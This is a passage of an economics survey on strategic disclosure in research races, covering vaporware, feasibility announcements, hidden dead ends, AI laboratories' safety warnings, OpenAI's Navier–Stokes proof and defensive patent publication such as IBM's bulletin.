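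A firm that wants to keep entrants away may prefer to announce the product it expects to make rather than publish its results, since a preannouncement reveals much less. Preannouncements are common in software. Gill cites figures from Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) showing that, of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, 60% came out at least six months after the announcement and 22% at least a year after.

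Some of these announcements may have been meant for competitors. Gill quotes a 1997 article by Lilly and Walters, who reported that experts saw Netscape's early announcement of electronic publishing software as a move to keep Microsoft out of that market. This is evidence of how observers interpreted the announcement, not of whether Microsoft changed its plans.

Boeing's 7E7 airliner is a clearer example of a company trying to show commitment. Boeing released details of the plane in stages, starting with a press release in which it said the 7E7 designation "signals the company's commitment" to developing the airplane. The name gave competitors no technical knowledge they could use. The later details revealed a little more, but they also showed that Boeing was spending money on the project. Gill suggests that this sequence of announcements could be an example of strategic disclosure.

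Preannouncements also reach customers. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, study products that become more useful as more people use them, such as operating systems. A new product has to compete with the installed base of the established one, meaning the people who have already bought it. Because the first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else, customers may stay with the old product even if the new one is better.

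An early announcement can persuade customers to wait. Suppose an established product has a million users and gains 50,000 a month. A newcomer that announces its product a year before launch could keep up to 600,000 people from adopting the established one. An established firm can also keep competitors out by announcing an upgrade whenever one is about to enter the market. An entrant that expects customers to wait for the upgrade has less reason to develop its own product.

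### Announcing products that do not exist

If announcements deter entrants, firms will be tempted to announce products they don't have, which the computer industry calls "vaporware." Gill quotes a 1995 article by Robertson and colleagues reporting competitors' complaints that Microsoft sometimes announced software before developing it.

*Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) shows that product announcements can keep entrants out even when everyone knows that some announcements are false. Only the established firm knows whether it has a new version of its product. An entrant will make money if the firm has nothing new and will lose its entry costs if the firm has a new version. Because the entrant cannot tell which kind of firm it is facing, it stays out if enough firms really do have new versions.

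To keep up the pretense, a firm with nothing new must also behave like one with a new version. This costs it money, because customers who think a better version may be coming will pay less for the current one. Haan shows in the *Supplemental Materials* to the article that if everyone knew the firm had nothing new, it would sell to 5/11 of its potential customers in the first period. When it bluffs, it sells to half of them, as a firm with a new version would.

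If half of all established firms have a new version, Haan's formulas imply that a successful bluff cuts an entrant's expected earnings by nearly 60% but raises the bluffing firm's profit by only about 3%. The gain is small because the firm avoids a competitor but has to sell its current product more cheaply.

When a firm does have a new version, its customers can't be sure that one is coming, so they pay more for the old version than they would if they knew. Haan finds that consumers lose on average when firms can bluff. But bluffing also makes research more profitable, because a firm whose research failed can pretend that it succeeded, while a firm that did no research cannot. Some firms will therefore start projects that they would not have started otherwise, and consumers may gain from the ones that succeed.

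An announcement can also suggest to the entrant that the market is worth entering. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* (Ofek and Turut, 2013) studies an established firm and a potential entrant, each with private information about how well a new product would sell. The established firm can announce truthfully, bluff or say nothing. An announcement warns the entrant of competition, but the entrant may also take it as evidence of demand.

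### What makes an announcement costly to fake

The leader in Gill's model is believable because it publishes the result itself, which also gives rivals useful knowledge. A preannouncement avoids most of this spillover, so something else has to make it believable.

Announcing a launch date helps a firm signal commitment, because everyone can see whether the firm meets it. Boeing said that the 7E7 would enter service in 2008, and OpenAI has set dated targets for automating AI research. In the model of Bayus, Jain and Rao, which Gill summarizes, a firm can announce an early date to show an entrant that its development costs are low, if competition authorities punish firms for missing announced dates. A firm with high costs would expect to miss an early date and pay the penalty, so it would rather announce a later one.

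Even without a legal penalty, a firm that lies about its plans risks its reputation. In Levy, *Vaporware*, customers don't know when a firm will be able to release an upgrade. A firm that can only release it late gains customers by promising an earlier date, but damages its reputation for telling the truth. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2005), in *Vaporware*, also treat reputation as the main check on false announcements. Concern for reputation should restrain a start-up whose survival depends on its first product less than a company that expects to announce products for decades.

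Reputation discourages bluffing less when honest firms are often late too. Of the 123 software products in Bayus, Jain and Rao's sample, 47% came out more than three months behind schedule. When delays are this common, customers and rivals cannot easily tell a bluff from an ordinary delay, and a bluffing firm can blame engineering problems. Boeing's airplane, by then called the 787, was not a bluff, but it first carried airline passengers in 2011, three years late.

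Investors punish delays. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that had missed their launch dates and found that announcing the delay reduced a firm's market value by 5.25% on average, or about $119 million. Shareholders may also sue. Jansen gives the example of Apple, which announced its Lisa computer and Twiggy disk drive early and delivered them very late. Shareholders accused the company of securities fraud, and the two sides settled out of court.

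Rivals may get less protection from announcements meant to discourage them. In the US government's licensing case against Microsoft in 1994 and 1995, the judge recognized that early announcements could harm competition but, as Jansen notes, did not restrict them.

A false release date does more damage to a rival that cannot return to the project. In Gill's model the decision to quit is final, so an announcement that makes B quit keeps it out whatever happens later. If B has only moved its engineers to other projects, it can bring them back when the date passes without a product. It will have lost some time, and it will probably take the next date less seriously.

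## Telling a rival that the goal can be reached

In the models of the last two sections, both firms know that the remaining research can be done, but not how long the next breakthrough will take. In a new field, often nobody knows whether a problem can be solved. The first firm to solve it can then encourage its rivals by announcing its success, even if it reveals nothing about its method.

### Good news for the firm that is behind

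Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studies a race in which the firms don't know the true hazard rate. When firm A reaches an intermediate result, firm B is further behind and less likely to win. But B also learns that the project may be easier than it feared. Choi puts B's reasoning as "If you can do that, why not me?" Whether B works more or less after A's success depends on which effect is stronger.

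Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first stage can be solved, and that if it can, each firm solves it at a rate of 0.5 a year. B has searched for two years without success and believes that A has failed too. By Bayes' rule, B should put the chance that the stage is solvable at 12%, so it can expect to succeed at a rate of about 0.06 a year. If A then proves that it has solved the stage, B's expected rate rises more than eightfold, to 0.5, for the same effort. In Kocourek's race, where B already knew that the stage was solvable, B cut its effort by less than a third after such news.

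The news matters less if it comes early. After three months of failure, B would still put the chance that the stage is solvable at 44%, and learning of A's success would only slightly more than double B's expected rate.

Jansen (1999), in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, calls the discouraging effect of a rival's lead the "strategic effect" and the encouraging effect of a rival's success the "informational effect". To illustrate the informational effect, the paper uses an example from Choi: after IBM's breakthrough in superconductivity in 1986, other laboratories rushed into the field.

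Jansen isolates the informational effect in a model where each firm learns in the first stage only whether the project is easy or difficult, so neither firm gets ahead. A firm that learns the project is easy usually prefers to keep this secret. If firms cannot prove what they have learned, they never reveal all of it, and in one equilibrium they reveal nothing.

Good news is harder to hide if firms can prove what they know. A firm with bad news will show it to discourage its rival, so the rival can guess that a silent firm has good news. Jansen finds that firms reveal everything when they share very little or very much of their revenue, but not when they share a moderate amount. In many real projects, a firm cannot prove that it has learned nothing encouraging, so its rival cannot conclude from its silence that it has good news.

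### Why early success is public and late success secret

In Choi's model, A cannot hide its success. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (Bag and Dasgupta, 1995) lets firms choose whether to announce theirs. The firms are uncertain about each other's type and about whether the project is feasible. A firm announces its first-stage success if that success comes early enough in the race, and otherwise keeps quiet.

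Song and Zhao find the same pattern in the model from the first section, in which firms that have found nothing eventually quit. The pattern arises because firms lose confidence as they search. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) had already shown that firms unsure of the hazard rate grow more pessimistic over time, spend less on research and may leave the race. Song and Zhao add the possibility that a successful firm keeps quiet and waits for its discouraged rival to leave.

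In their model, the first stage is either solvable, in which case each firm solves it at rate H, or impossible. Let α be the chance that the firms give at the start to its being solvable. As long as both firms would disclose a solution, a firm that has seen none by time t believes that the stage is solvable with probability

αe^(−2Ht) / (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α).

The 2 is there because two firms have searched and failed.

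In Song and Zhao's numerical example, α is 0.8 and H is 1. If we count time in years, a solvable first stage takes one firm a year on average, and the second stage takes two. Working on the second stage costs nothing. Solving the first stage is worth 1 and the second 0.2. If A discloses its solution, it collects the 1 immediately, and B can then start the second stage alongside it. Each firm has an even chance of winning that stage, so disclosure is worth 1.1 to A.

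If A hides its solution and B quits, A will eventually collect the full 1.2. But if B solves the first stage before it quits, and before A has finished the second, each firm can expect only 0.6. The risk of hiding the solution therefore depends on how soon B will quit. If B will search for another year, hiding it is worth only 0.89 to A, so A should disclose. If B is about to quit, hiding it is worth almost 1.2. Hiding and disclosing are equally good for A when B has ten weeks left.

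The cost of research determines when these ten weeks begin. If it costs 0.8 a year, a firm with no solution quits after about 15 weeks, so firms disclose only solutions they find in the first five weeks. If it costs 0.2 a year, a firm with no solution searches for about 18 months, and firms disclose solutions they find in the first 16 months.

At the higher cost, a firm quits while it still thinks there is a 73% chance that the first stage is solvable. At the lower cost, it continues until that estimate falls to 18%. In both cases, A's announcement would keep B in the race just as B was about to leave.

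A discloses early to collect the reward for the first stage before B can claim a share, not to influence B, even though disclosure helps B progress. If the final product were worth more than twice as much as the intermediate one, A would do better to hide its solution from the start. Hiding is also better in a race like Kocourek's, where the first breakthrough earns nothing by itself, if disclosing it would let the rival catch up. So in this model, a competitor has a reason to publish early results only if those results earn a reward of their own.

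If A could prove, without revealing its solution, that it had solved the first stage, it would keep its lead, because B would still have to solve that stage. But if B had been about to quit, it would probably stay in the race, and A would get no reward for the disclosure.

### How rivals scare each other off

Secrecy has another drawback in Song and Zhao's model. Once the firms start to hide their solutions, each worries that the other may already have one, in which case its own solution would earn only half the total reward. This gives it less reason to continue. But it also doesn't know that its rival has failed, so it loses faith in the project more slowly.

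When research is expensive, the first concern is stronger. At a cost of 0.8 a year, two competing firms that find nothing spend a combined 0.588 years on the first stage before both quit. A firm with no competitor would search for 0.693 years. If the stage is solvable, the firm with no competitor therefore has a 50% chance of solving it, compared with 44% for the two competitors together. At a cost of 0.2 a year, both chances are about 95%, and the competitors do very slightly better.

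Song and Zhao suggest that a defense ministry that badly needs a difficult invention might do better to give the project to one company than to invite two to compete. They assume that success matters far more to the ministry than what the research costs, and that the single company would search as efficiently as it would under competition.

### Hiding dead ends

A firm may instead discover that a line of research leads nowhere. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) explains why the firm would usually keep this secret too.

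In their model, two firms, A and B, start on a risky line of research that may be a dead end. Either can switch to a safe line, which is less valuable but certain to produce something eventually. A firm's successes are public, for instance because it has to patent them, but its rival can't see when it reaches a dead end. If A reaches one, it moves to the safe line without telling B, because it has that line to itself for as long as B stays on the risky one. A keeps quiet even if the prize on the safe line is very small.

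B knows that A might do this, so it takes A's lack of a patent as a bad sign. Suppose the risky line starts with a 50% chance of being good, and A gets an answer about it, good or bad, at a rate of one a year. If B has found nothing itself and seen nothing from A, it should put the chance that the line is good at 33% after one year and 25% after two. If A worked twice as fast, B's estimate would fall to 25% after one year.

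A slow firm with a fast rival therefore becomes pessimistic first, and in Akcigit and Liu's equilibrium it eventually abandons the risky line even though the line may be good. The fast firm keeps going until it finds an answer or sees one from its rival, but it may waste time on a line the slow firm already knows is a dead end. Neither mistake would happen if both firms shared what they found.

Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect payments from both firms and use the money to reward reports of dead ends. The reward has to be large enough to offset the advantage the reporting firm gives up.

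In one of their examples, Andrew Wiles hid both progress and failure by working on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years. He published an old paper every six months so that colleagues would not guess what he was doing. When referees found a mistake in his first proof, other mathematicians asked him to make the proof public. He refused because someone else might have used his ideas to finish it. By then everyone knew he thought he had a proof, so he could protect only its content.

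### When revealing failures makes no difference

The firms in Akcigit and Liu's model would do better as a group if they shared their failures. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) shows that competition can eliminate all of this benefit.

They study firms that are considering the same investment. If the project is good, the first to invest takes all the revenue. While waiting, each firm may discover that the project is bad. If firms can keep such discoveries private, the first to invest faces what economists call the winner's curse. It has to consider that its rivals may have held back because they found out the project is bad.

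Suppose two firms are considering a project that has a 50% chance of being good, and investing costs 70% of the revenue that a good project would bring. If the project is bad, each firm discovers this at a rate of 0.8 a year. A firm will invest only when it is at least 70% confident that the project is good. Without bad news, the firms reach that confidence after about six months if all failures are public, but only after almost 13 months if all failures are private.

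Public disclosure lets the firms learn faster and so invest earlier, but it doesn't raise their average profit or their success rate. Under both rules, each firm tries to beat the other by investing as soon as it can expect to break even, so 30% of investments fail and the firms earn nothing on average.

This result holds only if the firms are alike. If one discloses less than the other, it gains an advantage by learning from its rival's failures without revealing its own. Bobtcheff and colleagues find that the total benefit is then greatest when one firm discloses everything and the other nothing. In their model, a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best, because a small one persuades almost no firms to disclose and a large one persuades them all.

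Their conclusion is less favorable to openness than Akcigit and Liu's, and they attribute the difference to what firms can learn. In their model, firms watch for signs of failure, while in the earlier model firms can also see one another's successes. In both models, a firm acting alone has a reason to keep its failures secret.

### Safety warnings that suggest progress

An announcement meant for others can also encourage a rival. In Ding's model, laboratory A has verified evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. It can either warn the public, so that software companies and others can protect themselves, or say nothing. Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

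A competing laboratory, B, has to decide whether to make its next research investment early, for example by bringing forward a training run. Ding calls investing early "pursuit". B accepts that the danger is real but wants to know whether A is advanced, meaning that A has reached a technical milestone. In the main model, an advanced laboratory's lead is contestable, so B can still catch up if it hurries.

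Let q be the share of advanced laboratories among those with evidence of danger. Let v_H be what hurrying is worth to B if A is advanced, and v_L what it is worth if A is not. Hurrying costs B an amount c, and knowing that the danger is real adds a further cost h, because haste then makes an accident more likely. After a warning, B gains by hurrying only if the chance that A is advanced is above

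u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L).

Ding shows that warnings provoke pursuit exactly when q is greater than u.

In Ding's numerical example, hurrying is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. The costs c and h are both 3, so u is 0.6. Advanced laboratories make up 70% of those with evidence of danger and 10% of the rest. If the law required laboratories to publish such evidence, B would put the chance that a publishing A was advanced at 70% and would always hurry.

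When warnings are voluntary, B also has to consider which laboratories choose to give them. In the example, A gains 4 from giving a warning, through the protection it makes possible and any outside reward. A loses between 0 and 12 by preparing the warning, with every amount equally likely. If B responds by hurrying, an advanced laboratory loses another 3 because it has a valuable lead, while any other laboratory loses only 1. Advanced laboratories are therefore more likely to keep quiet about the same evidence.

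B gains from hurrying after a warning only if more than 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories. If B hurried after every warning, only 8% of advanced laboratories with evidence of danger would warn, compared with 25% of the others. Just 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so B would do better to keep to its plans. If B never hurried, a third of each group would warn and 70% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so B would do better to hurry. In equilibrium, B hurries after 61% of warnings, and 18% of advanced laboratories and 28% of the others warn. Exactly 60% of warnings then come from advanced laboratories, which leaves B indifferent between hurrying and keeping to its plans.

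Ding also considers rivals that differ in how much it costs them to hurry. Some then respond to a warning and others don't, so the figure of 61% need not mean that a company decides by chance. The main results change little in this version.

### Rewards and private channels

A government that wants more warnings might pay for them. If the return to warning rises from 4 to 7, the share of laboratories that warn rises to 33% among advanced laboratories and 50% among others. But the rival now pursues the goal after every warning. An observer who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them, from almost the same mix of laboratories, and would not notice that each had become more likely to prompt a rival to pursue the goal.

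In the example, warnings slightly reduce the risk of an accident when the return is 4. When the return is 7, warnings increase the risk, because hurried research adds more risk than better protection removes.

Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident in Ding's model. A laboratory's only reason to warn is then that it would itself suffer in an accident, so it wouldn't go to the trouble of preparing a warning, and accept the competition that might follow, if it expected the warning to make an accident more likely. A warning might not reduce the risk if the laboratory gains publicity from it, or if it protects the laboratory's own users while hurried research endangers other people, whose losses the laboratory ignores.

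Laboratories could instead report the danger confidentially to people who can protect against it. Suppose a confidential report reaches somewhat fewer of them than a public warning does, so it is worth 3.75 to A rather than 4. When Ding adds this option to the example, the chance that a public warning leads to pursuit falls from 61% to 8%.

The new figure comes from an advanced laboratory's choice between reporting confidentially, which gives up 0.25, and warning in public, which risks losing 3. If B pursued after more than one in twelve public warnings, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. B would then know that public warnings came only from laboratories that were not advanced, and would stop pursuing. B therefore ends up pursuing after one in twelve public warnings. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially, and the rest still warn in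 public.

The share of advanced laboratories that report danger in one way or the other rises from 18% to 31%, and the share of other laboratories from 28% to 33%. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much as before, though still by only 0.16 percentage points. These results depend on the assumption that the channel is secure, so that B never learns of a confidential report. Real reports might leak, especially if many software companies have to receive them.

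### If the lead is too large to overcome

Ding notes that the result reverses if the advanced laboratory's lead is insurmountable, because evidence of progress then discourages B. An advanced laboratory gains the most from discouraging B, so it becomes more willing than the others to warn.

Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), whose work Ding summarizes, study milestones that show both that a goal is feasible and that the leader has moved further ahead. The first effect encourages rivals and the second deters them, and the paper finds that firms disclose when the deterrent effect is stronger. A laboratory that is ahead therefore has to judge whether its rivals think they can catch up.

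Ding's numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real laboratories. The model also leaves out any direct information a real warning would contain about a system's abilities, so B can learn about A's progress only by inference. To test the model, Ding suggests comparing the dates of a competitor's actions with its plans before the warning. Researchers would also have to distinguish hurried research from purely defensive steps, such as giving more security experts access to an existing AI system.

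### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem

In at least one recent case, an AI company said that news of someone else's success had prompted its own work. The case concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that a singularity can form.

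Ding describes this as a targeted effort that OpenAI launched within days of hearing rumors of an outside breakthrough. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) confirms that the rumors prompted the effort, but reports that work began the same day, September 1, and was not aimed at Navier–Stokes at first. OpenAI had heard that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and it gave its system all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

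The system also tried some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. Nearly 100 AI agents solved a version of that question in about 50 hours. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

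OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave much the same reason as Choi's imaginary firm. Axios reports that OpenAI had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem, and quotes Altman as saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

The rumor was also wrong. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI still thought they had solved Navier–Stokes when it finished its own proof and contacted them. It had spent millions of dollars partly because of the rumor.

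In Kocourek's race, A has to prove its breakthrough before B will slow down. But an unverified rumor can make B speed up if trying takes few resources compared with what success would be worth. In Ding's formula, u is small when hurrying takes few resources, so even weak evidence can provoke pursuit.

OpenAI may have learned more than that a solution existed. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether the company had followed a direction it learned of from his and Alpöge's work, and whether their private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had played a role. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models. If it did, some of the content of their work may also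 have reached OpenAI.

OpenAI says that both the rumor and a new model inspired the effort. It had been training the model since August 28 and was impressed by the model's results in mathematics. The rumor may only have led OpenAI to try the same problems a few weeks sooner than it otherwise would have.

Companies racing to build better models may not react in the same way. OpenAI could move thousands of agents from one problem to another within days, and a few days' work was enough to find the proof. A large training run takes much longer and needs chips and staff that a company may already have committed to something else, so a company that hears of a rival's success may be unable to respond quickly even if it wants to.

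The mathematicians' reported success also involved problems that could be stated exactly and whose solutions a computer could check. After the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof, another OpenAI model took only 17 hours to translate it into a form that software could verify. A rumor that a competitor has doubled its research speed is much vaguer, and a company that hears it may not know what to try or how to tell whether an attempt has worked.

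Finally, the rumor probably changed OpenAI's beliefs more than news about AI development usually would. Mathematicians had failed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, so there was good reason to doubt that anyone would solve it soon. AI developers generally expect their next model to be better than their last, so when they hear that a competitor has built a better one, they may learn how far behind they are but little about whether such a model is possible.

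## Publishing results so that a rival cannot patent them

In the models discussed so far, a disclosure affects a rival by changing what it knows or believes. A publication can also hurt a rival that never reads it, because patent examiners judge every application against what is already public. If one firm publishes part of an invention, another may no longer be able to patent the whole invention.

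### What counts as prior art

Prior art is what is already public and therefore counts against a later patent claim. Journal articles, dissertations, public demonstrations and some offers for sale qualify. *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) explains the two relevant tests. A claim fails the novelty test if a single earlier source describes every element of the invention in enough detail for a skilled practitioner to make it work. It fails the non-obviousness test if someone with ordinary skill in the field would have found the step from the prior art to the invention obvious. For the second test, examiners can combine several sources, provided there was some reason to combine them.

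A firm that wants to block a rival will usually rely on the second test, obviousness. If it could describe every element of the invention, it would apply for the patent itself. With only an intermediate result it can't do that, but it can publish the result (a "defensive publication") and hope that the rest of the rival's invention then looks obvious.

Publishing results to block a rival's patent can backfire. US courts treat other firms' failure to make an invention as evidence that it was not obvious, so a firm that publishes part of a solution and then struggles to complete it may strengthen its rival's case for a patent.

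A firm's own publications can also prevent it from patenting its results. The United States gives inventors a grace period of one year after publishing in which they can still apply for a patent. Many other countries have no such period, so a firm may lose the ability to patent its results there as soon as it publishes them.

### First to invent and first to file

Until 2013, the United States gave a contested patent to the first inventor, even if someone else applied sooner. The America Invents Act, which became law in September 2011 (Schacht and Thomas, 2012, *The Leahy-Smith America Invents Act*), replaced this with a "first-inventor-to-file" rule.

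*Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) illustrates the change with two biologists. Biologist A makes a discovery on January 1 and records it in a notebook. Biologist B makes the same discovery on March 1 and applies for a patent on April 10, a month before A does. A gets the patent under the old first-to-invent rule, because the notebook shows that A made the discovery first, but B gets it under the new first-to-file rule.

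The new rule also matters if B publishes on April 10 instead of applying. Under the old rule, A could use the notebook to show that the invention came before B's paper, and the paper would block A's patent only if A applied more than a year after it appeared. Under the new rule, the paper blocks A's patent immediately unless A has already published the discovery. Until the leader in a race files, someone else's publication can therefore block its patent.

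An inventor can reduce this risk by publishing first and filing within a year. According to a column from ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, this exception is meant to protect inventors from others who reach the patent office first. An inventor who wants patents abroad usually can't rely on it.

### The laggard as spoiler

Parchomovsky (2000), in *Publish or perish*, argues that a firm losing a patent race will often do better to publish its results, so that the winner cannot get a patent. Most models of patent races assume that the loser does nothing. Suppose firm A has designed a computer chip that is 10% faster than the best one available, which is enough of an advance for a patent. Firm B's design is only 5% faster, which is not enough. If B publishes its design, A's chip is only about 5% faster than the best public design, so A may not get a patent either.

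B can then use its own design without paying A for a license, and it may later be able to patent improvements. Parchomovsky expects a firm to publish when it thinks a rival will file for a patent first. The rival may be ahead because it started earlier, has better staff or can borrow more cheaply, or because the firm chose to spend its money on other projects. If several firms reason this way, nobody gets a patent.

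Lichtman and colleagues are more skeptical. A laggard might still overtake the leader, in which case the patent it spoils would have been its own. Let p be its chance of doing so, L the amount by which publication reduces the patent's value, and v the profit the laggard can make from whatever nobody can now patent. The laggard should publish only if

v > pL.

If publication cuts the patent's value from 100 to 60 and v is 10, the laggard should publish only if its chance of winning is below 25%. They expect v to be small because every other firm can also use the published result.

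They also thought that the law let laggards block a patent at the wrong time, before anyone had made the invention, when a laggard still had some hope of winning the patent itself. Once the leader had provably made the invention, the laggard had nothing to lose by publishing, but the leader then had a full year to file. The America Invents Act largely removes this obstacle. A laggard that expects its rival to file next month can publish a partial result today and may still stop the patent.

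### Publishing to gain time

Publication can also help a laggard that still wants to win. Suppose an invention earns a patent only if it is at least three steps ahead of the prior art. Firms A and B are working along the same path in secret, and A has taken two steps while B has taken one. Each takes further steps at a hazard rate of 1 a year, so the next step is equally likely to be A's or B's. The patent is worth 100, and each firm spends 5 a year on research until one of them wins. (These numbers are illustrative.)

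If neither firm publishes, A needs one more step and B needs two. B wins only if it takes both of the next two steps, so its chance of winning is 25%.

Now suppose B publishes its one step. This moves the prior art, and with it the threshold for a patent, forward by one step. A learns nothing, because it had already taken that step, but it now needs two more steps and B needs three. B will win if it takes at least three of the next four steps, and the chance of that is 31%.

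| | B's chance of winning | Average time until someone wins | Value of A's position | Value of B's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm publishes | 25% | 9 months | 71 | 21 |
| B publishes its one step | 31% | 19 months | 61 | 23 |
| Whichever firm is behind always publishes everything | 33% | 48 months | 47 | 13 |

B gains about 2 by publishing, while A loses about 10. The difference between A's loss and B's gain is what the two firms spend on the extra ten months of research. If research cost more than about 8 a year, B would do better not to publish, because the longer race would cost it more than its better odds of winning were worth. Publishing would also be pointless if the firms were level, since it would lengthen the race without changing the odds.

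In the last row, the firm that is behind always publishes all its results. The patent then goes to the first firm to get three steps ahead of the other, which takes four years on average. B's chance of winning is slightly better than in the second row, but its position is worth much less than if nobody had published.

Bar (2006) models a race in which the firms themselves decide how far the public state of the art advances. In Valentine and colleagues' summary of the model, a firm publishes only when it is far enough behind and its rival is close to a patent, and even then it publishes as little as it can. Similarly, in our example, if A still needed several steps, B could wait, because it might catch up in the meantime and not need to publish.

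B has to know how close A is to filing for a patent. Bar assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. A real laggard may misjudge this and publish too late, or it may raise the threshold for its own patent to stop a rival that was nowhere near filing.

*Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) shows that a firm may publish even if it plans to patent related work, because publication prolongs the race. B is in this position in our example. The older explanation of defensive publication was that firms publish only what they don't intend to patent.

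### Paying a rival to keep quiet

Since B gains 2 by publishing and A loses 10, both would be better off if A paid B 5 not to publish. Parchomovsky notes that a laggard could use the threat of publication to get a license, but doubts that such deals are common. A leader that paid one firm might receive threats from many others and have no way to tell which were real.

Lichtman and colleagues think this is less of a problem than it seems. Someone selling a secret usually can't show it to the buyer without giving it away, but B can show its finished article during the talks. B was going to publish the article anyway, so it loses nothing if the talks fail.

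They see other obstacles. B has to convince A that it would publish rather than keep trying for the patent. Every week of negotiation brings A closer to filing. A payment from one competitor to another may also break antitrust law. When firms do reach such agreements, the public never sees the result that the laggard threatened to publish.

### Why a leader might publish

A leader can also gain by publishing if this makes the laggard quit. Lichtman and colleagues give an example in which two firms must each pay 35 to stay in a race for a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects a profit of 25, while the laggard expects 5. If the leader publishes some of its work, the patent's value falls to 70 and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 40% to 45%. The laggard can now expect only 31.5 from the patent, less than the 35 it must pay, so it quits. The leader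 then pays 35 for a patent worth 70, and its profit rises from 25 to 35.

In this example, publishing does not raise the leader's research costs. Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti (2000), in *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race*, point out that publication lengthens the race and so makes it more expensive, which may discourage the laggard. But the longer race also raises the leader's costs.

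Raising the cost of research in the three-step race from 5 to 25 a year shows the problem. B would still compete if nobody published, but would quit if A published the first step. A would then need two more steps, which would take two years on average and cost 50. Its position would be worth 50, compared with 56 if it had published nothing and kept competing with B.

A leader that only wants to show how far ahead it is has options that sacrifice less than publishing does. It can demonstrate its result to the rival in private, which need not create any prior art. Lichtman and colleagues also describe a nineteenth-century inventor who tested a new kind of pavement on a Boston avenue for six years. Any competitor could look at the road, but the Supreme Court accepted the test as an experiment, so it did not count against the inventor's patent.

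### IBM's bulletin

IBM, which was usually ahead of its rivals, ran the best-known program of defensive publication through its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, started in 1958. That year it published 119 inventions there and applied for patents on 378, according to *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings, 2012). By 1967 it was publishing 72% of the inventions its researchers reported. Disclosures peaked at 4,229 in 1990, when IBM patented only one invention in five.

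Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings argue that antitrust law explains this and that models of laggards don't. In 1956 IBM settled a government case by agreeing to license its patents to anyone who asked. This made its own patents less valuable to it, but another company's patent could still stop it from using an invention, so IBM published inventions to keep others from patenting them. It called the policy "freedom of action" and expanded the bulletin further after the government sued again in 1969. It cut the program back in the 1990s, when the cases were over and it had begun to reward patenting more. Its patent licensing revenue grew from $30 million in 1992 to $1.5 billion by 2000.

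IBM's researchers also had reasons of their own to use the bulletin. A patent earned them three points toward a career award, a disclosure earned one, and a scientific paper earned none. Former research directors told Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings that researchers seemed to prefer disclosures because patents took much longer. Some of the 4,229 disclosures in 1990 may therefore have had little to do with blocking rivals.

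Baker and colleagues, however, report evidence that IBM did make disclosures of the kind they model. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company that leads its industry can still be behind in particular races. But a company that publishes thousands of inventions a year for decades is probably not timing each disclosure to a competitor's progress.

### Fifty thousand research disclosures

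Other companies publish inventions in *Research Disclosure*, the commercial service mentioned in the first section. Since 2001, an international standard has required patent offices to check it when searching for prior art. Ganglmair and Kann (2025), in *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System*, studied 50,647 disclosures published there from 1960 to 2022. They trained a language model to predict which patent class each disclosure would have received, then compared the disclosures with US patents on similar subjects.

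Many of the disclosures predated similar patents. In the physics and computing category, more than 60% of those from the early 1990s appeared before anyone had applied for any of the three most similar patents, and nearly 40% appeared before anyone had applied for any of the ten most similar. Some technical terms, such as "spreadsheet" and "drag-and-drop", appeared in disclosures before they appeared in patents.

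This suggests that firms publish more than leftover inventions, but it doesn't show that publishing blocks rivals' patents. Ganglmair and Kann compare the disclosures only with patents that the US office granted, so each similar invention they found was patented despite the disclosure. Any application that a disclosure defeated is missing from the data.

*Research Disclosure* has also accepted anonymous submissions since at least 1968. An anonymous disclosure creates prior art just as a signed one does, but it can't show rivals that a particular firm is ahead or committed to a project. Firms that choose anonymity are therefore more likely to want to block patents than to discourage competitors. The share of anonymous disclosures varies widely between fields and over time.

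Defensive publication is common in at least some industries. Ganglmair and Kann cite a 2008 study by Henkel and Lernbecher, based on 56 interviews with German industrial firms. Seven out of ten companies in the study used defensive publication, for up to a third of their inventions.

### Corporate science after the America Invents Act

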